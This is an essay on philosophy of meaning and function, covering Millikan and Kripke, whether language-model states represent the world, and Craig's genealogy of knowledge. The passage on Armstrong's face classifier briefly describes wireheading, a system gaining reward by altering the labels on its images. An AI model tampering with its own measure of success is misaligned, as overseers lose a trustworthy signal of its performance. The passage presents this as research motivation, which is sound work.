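Nelson Goodman made the difficulty famous with the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green before a certain time and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that time and green afterwards. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue before that time and bleen afterwards, so to them green is the complicated property. Similarly, someone who invented a single verb for doing what the quoverfly rule requires would need an exception to state the hoverfly rule.

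Millikan concedes that she is assuming the quoverfly rule is objectively the more complicated one, and that this assumption rests on a metaphysical distinction between natural properties and artificial ones such as grue. She does not defend the distinction, because she aims to solve Kripke's problem and not Goodman's. Goodman asked how we can know which properties to rely on when we predict, whereas Kripke asked what it is to mean one thing and not another. Someone can answer Kripke's question while assuming that the world has natural properties.

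This division of labor seems reasonable, but it limits what a function can do for a concept. The cook who groups tomatoes with lettuce uses her purpose to decide which likenesses matter, whereas Millikan uses objective likenesses to decide which purpose the fly has. On this account, a concept's function can't replace similarity as a guide to novel cases, because the function already depends on which ways of going on are similar.

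David Lewis answered Kripke in 1983 with natural properties alone, so one might wonder why she needs the biology. He said that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding, and so less eligible as something to intend. But evolutionary history also picks out which of the fly's many chases count, whereas on Lewis's view the most natural candidate has to fit the data about use in general.

Boghossian objects to Lewis that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both the properties that figure in laws of nature and the functions of arithmetic. The objection also applies to Millikan when she extends her account from hoverflies to "plus". The geometry of motion explains why the hoverfly's rule works, but arithmetic has no such physical mechanism. She could reply that masses and lengths combine by addition, so plus appears in the best explanations of physical success. But if the universe is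 finite, some numbers are too large to measure anything in it, and the reply may not cover them.

### Sums that nobody can do

Kripke's original function, which departs from plus at 57, poses little difficulty for Millikan. The clerk has never added numbers that large, but the people who taught him have. A trader who thought that 68 bottles and 57 bottles make 5 bottles would soon have lost money. If the purpose of the clerk's concept depends on the successes of the people he got it from, it depends on many sums that he has never done. The sceptic therefore has to choose a function that departs from plus only for sums that nobody has done. Boghossian's function meets this requirement because it departs from plus only for sums that nobody is able to do.

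Christopher Peacocke raised a related objection. He asked why a teleological theory should not give a belief a "reduced" content, which is true as long as those consequences of the belief that affect the believer are true. Someone who believes something about all stars would then have no belief about stars whose light can never reach her. Millikan answers that people's beliefs about *all* of something mostly concern small groups, such as the cookies they baked or the family's bicycles, where every member makes a difference. Those successes fix a general rule for "all", which then applies to the stars as well. The clerk could say that his successes with bottles fixed a general rule for "plus" in the same way.

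Millikan also says that no mechanism could produce beliefs with Peacocke's reduced contents in a principled way, because it would have to vary them according to what will affect the believer in the future. This argument is strong, but it does not apply to "plus". A person who means one of Boghossian's functions needs no special sensitivity to anything, because the function gives the same answers as plus up to the inaccessible numbers. Millikan's only argument against these functions is that their exception is idle, and that argument depends on natural properties.

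Another candidate, which that argument does not clearly exclude, is that adding inaccessible numbers may never have been part of what the concept *plus* was for, and that it has no correct answer for them. Similarly, a human heart cannot pump a thousand liters a minute, but no doctor would call this a malfunction, because pumping that much was never part of what hearts were for. Millikan would presumably treat our inability to add inaccessible numbers like the hoverfly's blind spot, as a failure to reach an ideal. She says that the condition a representation requires may even be physically impossible in a particular case. But in arithmetic, as with hearts, past successes seem to support an ideal without limits no better than a competence with limits.

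Boghossian concludes that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate, and he denies that adding other natural facts to our dispositions would help. He would rather give up the assumption that meaning is a natural phenomenon, but a naturalist could accept the indeterminacy instead. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan allows that what natural selection has selected for is often somewhat indeterminate, but says the indeterminacy is local. An indeterminacy confined to inaccessible numbers would never cause anybody to get a sum wrong.

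The indeterminacy would still matter to mathematicians, who make claims about all numbers, such as that for every x, x + 1 is greater than x. This law is true of plus and false of any function that has the value 5 for very large numbers. The clerk may cite his belief in the law as evidence that he means plus, but the sceptic will reply that by "every" the clerk means every accessible number. The indeterminacy would then be in a belief, where Bergman hoped to avoid it. The problem also extends beyond naturalism about meaning. Waxman and Warren argue that any philosophy of mathematics on which even basic arithmetic is largely determinate faces a serious challenge.

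### Whether a biological purpose supplies an "ought"

Kripke's remaining objection was that dispositions concern what the clerk *will* answer, while meaning concerns what he *should* answer. Millikan replies that a purpose sets a standard, which the blind hoverfly, for example, fails to meet.

This standard is weak. The rat that avoids corn has the biological purpose of avoiding the only food that would save it, but we would not say that it has any reason to avoid that food. If Kripke's "should" implies a reason or an obligation, Millikan has not accounted for it.

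Most philosophers accept that a meaningful word has conditions of correct application, and a biological purpose can provide those. They disagree about whether meaning also obliges anyone to use words correctly. Daniel Whiting thinks it does, at least when nothing overrides the obligation, while Anandi Hattiangadi and others think it does not, and Boghossian has doubts. Boghossian adds that even if the concept of meaning were normative, meaning itself might still be a natural property, just as a utilitarian can say that an act is good because it tends to promote happiness. Millikan (2005) does not want such an obligation in any case. She rejects the common assumption that prescriptive rules govern language, and compares the regularities of language to the biological norms that emerge from natural selection.

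Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that a biological account cannot explain even truth and falsity, because it yields only a poorer relation between an organism and the world. Mann and Pain (2022) reply in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that this objection combines two demands: that a content can be true or false, and that it is sensitive to how it represents something. They argue that the objection succeeds only if teleosemantic theories have to meet both.

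Millikan's account also has an advantage over a dispositional one. Boghossian points out that what the clerk means by "plus" explains why he is disposed to answer 125. If his meaning plus were that disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself. On Millikan's account, the clerk's meaning plus depends on a history that came before the disposition and can therefore help explain it.

Kripke also wanted the clerk to be able to justify his answer, but the clerk knows nothing about his evolutionary history. Millikan says that she is not looking for anything present to his mind. She answers people who ask how we know that we do not all mean quus by pointing out that if we did, the word "plus" would mean quus, so the sentence "We all mean plus" would still be true. This may explain why people are so seldom wrong when they say what they mean. But the sentence would also be true in a community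 that meant quus, so its truth is no evidence that ours means addition.

### What the lessons in arithmetic contribute

Millikan can derive the rat's purpose because she can state the inborn rule it comes from, but she states no such rule for "plus". She thinks the inborn human rules are probably very abstract and that discovering them is a job for psychologists. How arithmetic lessons bring out the capacity to mean plus is, for her, a further question. *Response to Kripke* therefore reads her as claiming only that our biological purposes make the choice between plus and quus non-arbitrary, without claiming outright that we mean plus.

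Different inborn rules would give the clerk different purposes. If the rule were "do whatever your teachers reward", the difficulty about his concept *signature* would return, and a clerk whose teacher always forgot to carry would acquire the purpose of answering 28 to 19 + 19. If the rule were "find what the examples have in common and continue in the same way", he might acquire the purpose of adding despite his teacher's mistake, provided enough of the examples involved no carrying. But he would also need a way of continuing that counts as "the same".

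Even the rat's rule, which forbids anything with "that taste", leaves open whether a perfumed soap counts. Presumably rats group tastes as they do because this kept their ancestors away from enough poisons. The derived purpose extends to the perfumed soap only if rats group its taste with the forbidden one. Psychologists could study how children group arithmetical examples, for instance by asking them to continue a series, but the answers would be evidence of the children's dispositions. To find out what the children mean, Millikan would still have to show which of these dispositions explain why people's ways of learning have succeeded.

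## What the internal states of neural networks represent

Philosophers who have tried to work out what the internal states of an artificial neural network represent disagree about as much as they do about the frog's. If a history of learning gives internal states their functions, the question should be easier to answer for a network than for a child. Engineers write the rule by which a network learns and can keep every example it learned from, while psychologists cannot yet state the inborn rules by which a child learns to add.

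### Training as a history of selection

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Numbers called weights determine how strongly the units in one layer affect those in the next. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begins its training with a stage called pre-training, which uses a huge collection of text. A program feeds the network the start of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program then changes each weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats the process with another passage.

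Most chatbots are also fine-tuned, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Further training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), count training as a form of selection. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, so the function of a configuration of weights is what it did to reduce error. As the network processes a text, the configuration produces activations, which are temporary patterns of numbers in each layer. These are the states that might represent something. Unlike random mutation in natural selection, training changes the weights in the direction of lower error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does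 not matter, and Garson's reply to Cummins about mutation supports them.

A more serious difference is that training usually changes a single network, which doesn't compete with others or leave copies. Garson's account requires a population, although the connections within one network might count as a population. Nicholas Shea's theory avoids this problem because it counts learning from feedback, as well as natural selection, as a source of functions in its own right. On this theory, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to reinforce the behavior that produces it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's theory to language models.

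### Whether a model that has met only text can be about coconuts

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one islander. Since it has never come across a coconut, its signal for "coconut" seems to have nothing to do with coconuts. A language model that has processed only text appears to be in the same position.

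Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some text-only models can nevertheless have states that are about the world, whether or not anybody interprets them that way. They do not claim that such models understand anything. From the theories of Millikan, Neander, Shea and others they extract two conditions that a state must meet to represent something:

1. The state carries information about that thing, through some causal connection with it.
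2. Selection or learning has given the system a function that involves that thing, so that the state can be wrong about it.

They think that text-only models meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they heard of it from others, who may also have only heard of it. Similarly, people who deal with coconuts write about them, and the model is one more link in the chain. Williams notes that people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. The reply from testimony is still fairly good, because human learners face the same difficulty.

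The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it may serve by doing so. They largely accept that pre-training alone supplies only the proximate one. But in fine-tuning, companies often instruct raters to prefer truthful answers. This gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, so when it produces a false one, it misrepresents something. More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt with worked examples can give the model a function for as long as the prompt lasts, by setting a task that depends on the world, such as matching color words to numerical color codes.

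They conclude that the states of CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions, are not about the world, because nothing in its training gave them a function of the right kind. This seems odd, since a photograph of a dog seems more closely linked to dogs than a rater's opinion of a sentence about them. If matching the photograph to "a dog on a beach" does not count as a task that involves dogs, it is not obvious why pleasing the rater should.

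### Whether raters reward truth or agreement

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting the second condition. It concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these states toward the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

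Suppose the raters all think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They reward the answer "Sydney" and mark down "Canberra", so training reinforces whatever led to "Sydney". Agreement with the raters explains every reinforcement, while truth explains only those where the raters were right. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that these models have access to truths only through the people who supply the text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

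The merchant's clerk who learned the concept *signature* from his employer's praise had the same problem. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could borrow Neander's condition and say that training favored agreement with the raters only as a means to truth. This works for the toad because worms fed toads and retinal images did not. During fine-tuning, though, a true answer that the raters reject is not rewarded. Truth matters to the company that wrote the instructions, and perhaps to customers who abandon an unreliable chatbot, but neither is part of the process that changed the weights, so the critics have the better argument on this point.

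However, their argument may prove too much. The reward model's scores directly changed the weights in fine-tuning, and those scores only approximate the raters' preferences. If we set truth aside because human beliefs influenced the weights more directly, it is hard to see why we should not set human beliefs aside in favor of the reward model's scores for the same reason.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, has a different objection. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content. The models' strong performance is why people ask whether they mean anything, and most of that performance comes from pre-training. GPT-3, for example, improved on earlier fine-tuned models across a range of tasks without any fine-tuning of its own.

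This objection is weaker, because functions do not depend on how much a process improves performance. The drinks machine in Panama acquired a new function without any change to its mechanism, and on a modern-history account only the latest round of selection matters. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning kept a particular state because it helped produce true answers or simply left it alone.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system can be competent about the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without having states directed at the world. So someone can accept its conclusion about content without lowering their opinion of what the models can do.

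### What a word embedding describes

Pre-training is easier to study in a small network. Word2vec, a method from 2013, trains such a network to predict missing words from the words around them, then uses some of its weights as word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If we subtract the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and add that of "woman", the result is close to the embedding of "queen".

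In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory analyzes one such algorithm with a Millikan-style theory, which derives a signal's content from what its consumer needs. He concludes that an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. On this view, the embedding of "queen" describes the word "queen", not queens themselves. He also regards embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for signals that describe and direct at once. A beaver's splash, for example, both reports danger and sends other beavers under water.

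A change in the angle of a bee's dance corresponds to a change in the place the dance represents. Mallory argues that transformations between embeddings likewise correspond to transformations of what the embeddings represent. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" might correspond to a change from contexts with "he" to contexts with "she".

His conclusion fits how word2vec works. Grindrod cites Levy and Goldberg's result that one version of the method in effect compresses a table of how strongly words and contexts are associated. But he warns against inferring too much from the raw text. Nobody had marked the words in it as masculine or feminine, yet the embeddings encode something like that distinction. A statistical analysis can reveal a hidden variable behind the patterns, and that variable may be part of what words mean. Mallory could reply that the embedding carries information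 about the hidden variable without having the function of carrying it.

### Maps inside the model

The activations of larger models often mirror something outside language. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the similarities among text-only models' activations for the words "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" modestly resemble the similarities people see among those colors. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from a model's activations.

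Williams argues that such a structural correspondence does not establish what a state represents. Correspondences are very common, and distances within a frog's brain activity might happen to match distances among asteroids. The match with colors could also be a by-product of how people use color words. If their usage mirrors the colors, a model that captures only the usage will mirror the colors too.

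Williams says that a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system exploits it. This means that later processing depends on the internal structure, and that the system's success depends on how well that structure matches the external one.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, some of its layers in effect add a particular list of numbers to the activations, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model processed other prompts changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

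Whether the match explains success depends on what counts as success. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anybody hears about it. The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to continue a text as people would. Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has. Pre-training reinforced continuations because they were probable, regardless of whether they were true, so a model with no further training still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw". Fine-tuning may support another description of the task, and Williams considers it a serious possibility that text-only models represent the real world. However, raters who had missed the news would also reward "Warsaw", so ordinary fine-tuning would not obviously make that answer an error.

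A model that plays a board game provides stronger evidence that internal states can represent more than word statistics. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A second program could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square's represented state, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

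Training scored only the predictions, but a good explanation of why training kept these weights would probably mention the board, because tracking the board made the predictions accurate. Similarly, natural selection favored hearts because they helped animals leave offspring, yet the function of a heart is to pump. This seems the best reply to the claim that pre-trained models represent only co-occurrence statistics, though it isn't conclusive. The list of moves determines the board, so every state that tracked a black square also tracked a certain kind of list. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello to a grammar and mention evidence that the network relies partly on a collection of shortcuts.

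Studies from 2025 traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, produces its answers. The same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. These features are unlikely to serve to record the contexts of one particular word, although they might still record patterns common to texts in all three languages. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings and accepts that models may come to track parts of the world, but points out that they do so by predicting text. According to many theories, meaning depends on acting in the world, taking part in social life or trying to find out what is true.

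### Meaning on the screen

Grindrod argues, separately from his objection about fine-tuning, that the word "Warsaw" in a chatbot's answer may be about Warsaw even if none of the model's activations are. Sceptics compare language models to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence, since the ant has not used that sentence. Grindrod thinks these sceptics are applying theories of mental content, which explain how a thought or perception comes to be about something, when they should apply theories of linguistic content, which explain how someone can use the words of a language that already exists.

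Grindrod applies two theories of the second sort, Millikan's account of language and Gareth Evans's account of names, and concludes that models produce meaningful words even though they don't meet plausible conditions for having mental content. On the account based on Evans, a model can use a name that others have established, but it cannot be one of the "producers" who sustain the practice of using that name.

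If he is right, asking a chatbot about a novel case is different from asking what its internal states apply to. When a chatbot says that a digital signature is a signature, whether its sentence is true depends on what the English word applies to, regardless of what is happening inside the model. Musker and Pavlick (2023), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, gave GPT-4 stories about makeshift mops and pencils modeled on those of Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman. GPT-4's verdicts were much like people's, and depended more on an object's structure and use than on its design history. These results are evidence about how GPT-4 applies the word "mop", but not yet about what any of its activations has the function of detecting.

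### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that content in AI systems does not depend on training history. A system has the *deployment function* of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded only token prediction. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

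A component can have a function even if its engineers don't know what it does. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted durable concrete, and according to the abstract, wanting that is enough to give the minerals the function of forming the plates.

On this account, as on Cummins's, a part's function depends on what it contributes now. But people's purposes set a standard for the whole system, so a part that fails to make its contribution counts as malfunctioning. The main argument for deployment functions is that researchers who study the internals of AI models usually want to explain why a model succeeds or fails at its present tasks, whatever training originally reinforced.

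This is a good reason for those researchers to use the notion. It does not answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's question of whether a model's states have content independently of human interpreters, because deployment functions depend on human intentions. The content can also differ between two copies of one network, which a defender can accept. Suppose a news agency uses one copy to state facts, while a pollster uses another to predict what most people would say. If Poland moved its capital and most people hadn't heard, the state that leads to "Warsaw" would be an error for the agency but not for the pollster.

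### A smile and the word "happy"

An example of Armstrong's leaves the function open even though we know everything about the training. He imagined a program that learns to classify photographs of faces. Every smiling face in its training set has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD". Then the program receives an unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY", a small case of model splintering. The trained state that makes it answer "happy" could have had the function of detecting any of four things:

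| Function of the state | Smile, "HAPPY" | Smile, "SAD" | No smile, "HAPPY" | No smile, "SAD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a smile | happy | happy | sad | sad |
| Detect the word | happy | sad | happy | sad |
| Detect both together | happy | sad | sad | sad |
| Detect at least one | happy | happy | happy | sad |

The training images include only the first and last kinds, on which all four rows agree. Millikan could separate food from small, dark things by asking what nourished the frog. Here the only counterpart to nourishment is agreement with the label, and the smile and the word predicted the label equally well, so the same test cannot separate them.

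Neander would ask which feature the trained network responds to. Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, expects a typical network to respond to the word, because the text is more prominent than the expression. If so, on Neander's account the state's function is to detect the word, even if the designers wanted it to detect emotions. On the deployment account, the designers' purpose determines the function, so the same state misrepresents the unsmiling face. But Aligned AI points out that the designers may have wanted a program that reads text, in which case answering "sad" would be wrong.

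The stakes are higher if the program can act on what it detects. Armstrong told Filan that he meant the example as a toy model of wireheading, in which a system gets its reward by tampering with the measure of success. In his version, the system becomes able to change the text on the images.

His team wanted a program that would work out both ways of extending the classification, by face and by word, and then ask a person which one was intended, instead of trying to discover the one true function of the trained state. They released an image set, HappyFaces, to test the first step. The program gets labeled images in which face and word always agree, and unlabeled images in which they sometimes conflict. It must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which unlabeled images contain a conflict.

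A method is better if it needs fewer conflicting images. When conflicting images made up 10 percent of the unlabeled images, the team's best score was 0.925 out of 1. Averaged over proportions from 0 to 30 percent, it was 0.903. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 0.75 is easy to reach. Two classifiers that both read the word would reach it, since one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. Still, an earlier method, DivDis, tends to work best when about half the images conflict, so doing well with 10 percent was progress when the team published the benchmark.

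The benchmark tests only the first two rows of the table. A commenter on the announcement suggested that a program prepared for every possible split would need more than two classifiers, and the table supports this. If a person says that the unsmiling face with "HAPPY" is sad, the answer rules out "detect the word" but fits both "detect a smile" and "detect both together". A second question, about a smiling face with "SAD", would distinguish the two. The person has to know what the classifier is for to answer either question.

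## Explaining a concept by the need it met, with knowledge as the example

The designers of an image classifier can usually say what they built it for, but nobody designed the concept *knowledge*, so its purpose is much harder to identify. Queloz (2021), in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, notes that every language seems to have a word for "know", which suggests that the concept meets some need people have everywhere. An explanation of that need has to show what people gain by sorting each other into those who know and those who do not, beyond what they gain from knowledge itself. An animal benefits from knowing where the water is even if it has no concept of knowledge.

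Philosophers had mostly tried to define knowledge, usually as true belief plus some further condition, and every definition met with counterexamples. Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, proposed to start from the need instead. Queloz calls the method pragmatic genealogy and finds earlier versions of it in David Hume and Friedrich Nietzsche. It has four steps:

1. Describe people with basic needs in a simplified situation, which Craig calls the state of nature, after a device in political theory.
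2. Work out what concept would help these people meet their needs.
3. Compare that concept with ours.
4. Explain the differences by adding needs that the first description left out.

### Finding someone worth asking

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams complained that his colleagues thought about knowledge as examiners do. An examiner already has the answer and wants to see whether the candidate has it too. More often, people want to find something out, such as whether a bear went into a cave, and look for someone who can tell them. Craig calls a person in this position an inquirer.

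His state of nature is a small community of people who cooperate, talk mostly face to face and differ in their skills. They cannot all be everywhere at once, so they depend on each other for information. They therefore need to tell good informants from bad ones, and to do so before they have the answer. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, use the name "protoknower" for the person these people would want to mark. Typically, someone who protoknows whether *p*:

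1. is as likely to be right about *p* as the inquirer's present needs require;
2. is honest;
3. can get the inquirer to believe the answer;
4. is within the inquirer's reach here and now;
5. speaks in a way the inquirer can understand;
6. has some detectable feature that goes with being right about *p*.

Being at the top of a tree may be a sign of a good informant about whether a tiger is approaching the village. Other signs are having often been right before and being able to give reasons. Craig does not treat the six items as necessary and sufficient conditions, because the concept is still useful when some of them are missing. This lets him explain why so many definitions of knowledge seem plausible although all have counterexamples. One definition requires a causal connection between the belief and the fact, another a reliable method, and a third a justification. Inquirers have reason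 to look for each of these as a sign of a good informant, but no reason to insist on just one.

Timothy Williamson, who thinks that knowledge is too basic to define, objects that Craig starts from a need for true beliefs as though this were more basic than the need for knowledge. Queloz (2018), in *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology*, replies that Craig only has to assume that people need truths, such as the truth about the bear, and can leave open whether they need to believe these truths or to know them. This seems right, because Craig sets out to explain why people need to recognize knowledge in others, which needs explaining on either assumption.

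### From one asker to any asker

Protoknowledge is not yet knowledge, because it depends on what one inquirer needs at one moment. The lookout in the tree, for example, stops being a protoknower for anyone who walks out of earshot. Craig describes a process of "objectivization," in roughly four stages, by which the concept would lose this dependence.

People begin to apply the concept to themselves. When somebody calls out "Who knows whether the tiger is coming?", those who hear have to consider whether they are qualified to answer. People also recommend informants to each other, and an informant has to be good enough for the person who receives the recommendation as well as the one who makes it. The more varied the people who might ask, the higher the standard, until the informant must be reliable enough for a very demanding inquirer. People also begin to treat a recommendation as a sign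 of a good informant, even when they can detect no other sign. A group that acts together may need only one member to have the information, so a hunting party can say that its scout knows where the deer are, though most of the hunters will never speak to him.

Queloz thinks similar pressures act on most concepts, though to different degrees. Much depends on people using the concept *contract* in exactly the same way, whereas someone choosing a wine does better with concepts that fit their own taste.

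Craig assumed that people in the state of nature would cooperate. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams asked how they could, since informants are often tempted to lie or to take too little care. If they valued accuracy and sincerity only as means to other things, they would tell the truth only when it suited them, and nobody could rely on them. He answered that a practice of sharing information is stable only if people value truthfulness for its own sake. Queloz calls such a practice "self-effacing", because it serves its function only to the extent that people engage in it for other reasons.

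If someone applied the functional criterion to honesty, asking in every new situation whether being honest would serve the purpose of honesty, they would be unreliable in the way Williams feared. A defender of the criterion can answer that philosophers and legislators may use it to work out what honesty requires, while everyone else tries to be honest. But then the criterion can't be a rule that ordinary users of the concept follow.

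### A stopped clock, a murderer and a tide gauge

A woman looks at a harbor clock that stopped at midnight. It happens to be noon, so her belief that it is twelve o'clock is true. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. But a passer-by who asks her gets the right answer, and her belief can count as protoknowledge even though it is true by luck. According to Kusch and McKenna, people in the state of nature do not distinguish beliefs that are true by accident from other true beliefs. Luck is excluded only with objectivization, because a very demanding inquirer won't accept an informant who is right by accident.

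The result is the usual one, but the concept's job supports it less firmly than this suggests. Most people who tell us the time have not checked that the clock is running, yet we are happy to recommend them as informants. Craig says that trying to detect freakish cases would take more time and energy than it is likely to save. Inquirers therefore have reason to want informants who are rarely wrong, but less reason to care about the unusual way this woman came to be right.

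Craig's example of an unhelpful knower is Luigi, who knows where he buried Mario's body but won't tell anyone, which makes him a bad informant for everybody. For the concept of knowledge to include him, objectivization has to remove the requirements that an informant be honest and accessible. The example of the hunters' scout supports only part of this extension, because the scout at least tells someone. One could add that the police also have a use for marking Luigi as a knower, since he is worth questioning and following. On that view, the concept's function is to mark people from whom one might get the truth, by whatever means.

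A tide gauge that always shows the right depth is accurate, accessible and easy to read, but hardly anyone would say, except as a joke, that it knows how deep the water is. Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information, and ties knowledge to informants. In the state of nature, it is useful to have separate concepts for the two because one has to consider whether a person is honest before relying on him, whereas a gauge only has to be in working order. But this reason no longer applies when honesty isn't required. If detectives follow Luigi to the grave, they use him much as a pilot uses the gauge. Craig's defender can say that Luigi, unlike the gauge, could answer if he chose. This separates them correctly, but someone who only wants the truth has no need to distinguish them that way.

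Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher raises a further problem. She teaches the theory of evolution competently, and her students learn it from her. She is as good an informant about human ancestry as her colleagues, yet it sounds odd to say she knows that humans evolved, because she doesn't believe it. Queloz takes belief to be only a typical sign of a good informant, so he can allow that she knows. Craig, however, concludes in his chapter on informants that a person who lacks the belief does not have genuine knowledge and is only a potential source of information. This is the more natural verdict, but it puts the teacher in the same category as the tide gauge, although she answers questions and people rightly trust her answers.

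Another objection, from Hilary Kornblith, is that animals know many things although they do not mark informants. He argues that knowledge is a natural kind that scientists of animal behavior study. Kusch and McKenna reply that what counts as a natural kind depends partly on the discipline. Sociologists of knowledge, for instance, study whatever a group collectively accepts, true or not. This reply defends Craig's project against Kornblith's, but it doesn't settle whether the everyday word "know" applies to a dog that remembers where it buried a bone.

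Most people would say that it does, and this would make sense if the concept of knowledge served to explain and predict behavior. If the dog knows where the bone is, we can predict where it will dig, and if Luigi knows where the body is, we can predict that he will steer the detectives away from it. The teacher will not argue for evolution over dinner, and nobody needs to attribute knowledge to a gauge to explain its readings. This function therefore seems to yield the ordinary verdict in all four cases. Craig considered starting from the interest in explaining other people's behavior but decided against it, because it is hard to say how widespread that interest is. Kusch and McKenna suggest that it could enter at a later stage, since marking Smith as a good informant about tigers already helps people predict what Smith will do.

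### Closing an inquiry and licensing an action

Other philosophers think that saying someone knows something mainly serves to signal that inquiry can stop. Still others think it identifies what people may treat as a reason for acting, assures a listener, or separates blameless from blameworthy conduct. A related idea is that knowledge is the standard for assertion, so people should assert only what they know.

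How we should extend the concept depends on which of these jobs it does. Suppose a passenger reads in last month's timetable that the ferry leaves at noon, and it does. She is only going on a day trip, so she can reasonably stop checking and walk to the pier. If "knows" marks the point at which a person may stop checking for herself and act, she knows when the ferry leaves. But a doctor who has to get a patient to the mainland should not rely on last month's timetable. If a knower must be a good enough informant for anyone who asks, the passenger doesn't know. If knowing requires whatever entitles her to assert the departure time, the answer may depend on whether she is talking to another tourist or to the doctor.

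The choice of function also affects the earlier cases. Luigi does not need to keep looking for the body, and he can act on his belief by staying away from the place. He therefore counts as knowing on either of the first two rival accounts, without any appeal to objectivization. The creationist teacher would not act on the claim that humans evolved, and she has ended her inquiry by accepting the opposite answer, so on these accounts she does not know that humans evolved.

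Kusch and McKenna answer that a concept may have several functions. They distinguish an artifact's designated functions, which are part of what it is, from accidental ones, such as using a screwdriver to stir a drink. A Swiss Army knife has several designated functions of equal standing. A beer glass may be for holding beer and for looking beautiful, but its maker can make it beautiful only in ways that let it hold beer. Marking informants and closing inquiry might likewise be functions of equal standing, or one might limit the other. One can argue that a good informant is someone who allows an inquirer to stop inquiring. Patrick Rysiew argues instead that pointing to someone who has the information is just one way of signaling that inquiry can stop.

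They prefer Craig's account for now because he worked it out in two books and showed how much it explains, while nobody has developed the alternatives as far. This is a reason to take his hypothesis seriously, but it doesn't settle whether the passenger knows. If the two functions are equal, the functional criterion implies both that she knows and that she doesn't.

### Hannon's function-first epistemology

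In *What's the point of knowledge?* (2019), Michael Hannon defends a simpler version of Craig's hypothesis. He holds that people use the concept of knowledge to identify reliable informants, and that they need this practice in order to survive, cooperate and flourish. He calls his approach function-first epistemology. Only some function-first theories are genealogical, as Kusch explains in a review of Steven Reynolds's *Knowledge as Acceptable Testimony*.

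Hannon argued in 2013 that the function supports contextualism, the view that the standard a person must meet to count as knowing depends on the speaker's situation. Kusch and McKenna give the example of someone with good but inconclusive evidence that Isla was at a party. He would offer himself as an informant about where she was to a friend over lunch, but not in a statement to the police.

The same function gives a reason against contextualism. People pass on reports about who knows what, and a report is of little use to a listener who doesn't know what standard the original speaker applied. John MacFarlane concludes that the relevant standard is the one used by whoever is now assessing the claim. Kusch and McKenna think a genealogist can explain why both views are attractive without choosing between them. If they are right, the function doesn't settle whose standard decides whether the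 ferry passenger knew.

Mikkel Gerken offers counterexamples to theories that infer a concept's meaning directly from its function. Suppose two friends are discussing the history of astronomy, and one remarks that Galileo knew in 1616 that the earth orbits the sun. Neither friend needs an informant about the solar system. Kusch and McKenna suggest that the remark describes Galileo as a good informant for the people of 1616, or for a hypothetical audience. They also say that Craig explains the concept of knowledge by a function that only some attributions of knowledge serve, and that people then apply the concept in other cases too. This second reply is better, but it means that a concept can correctly apply to a case where it doesn't serve its function.

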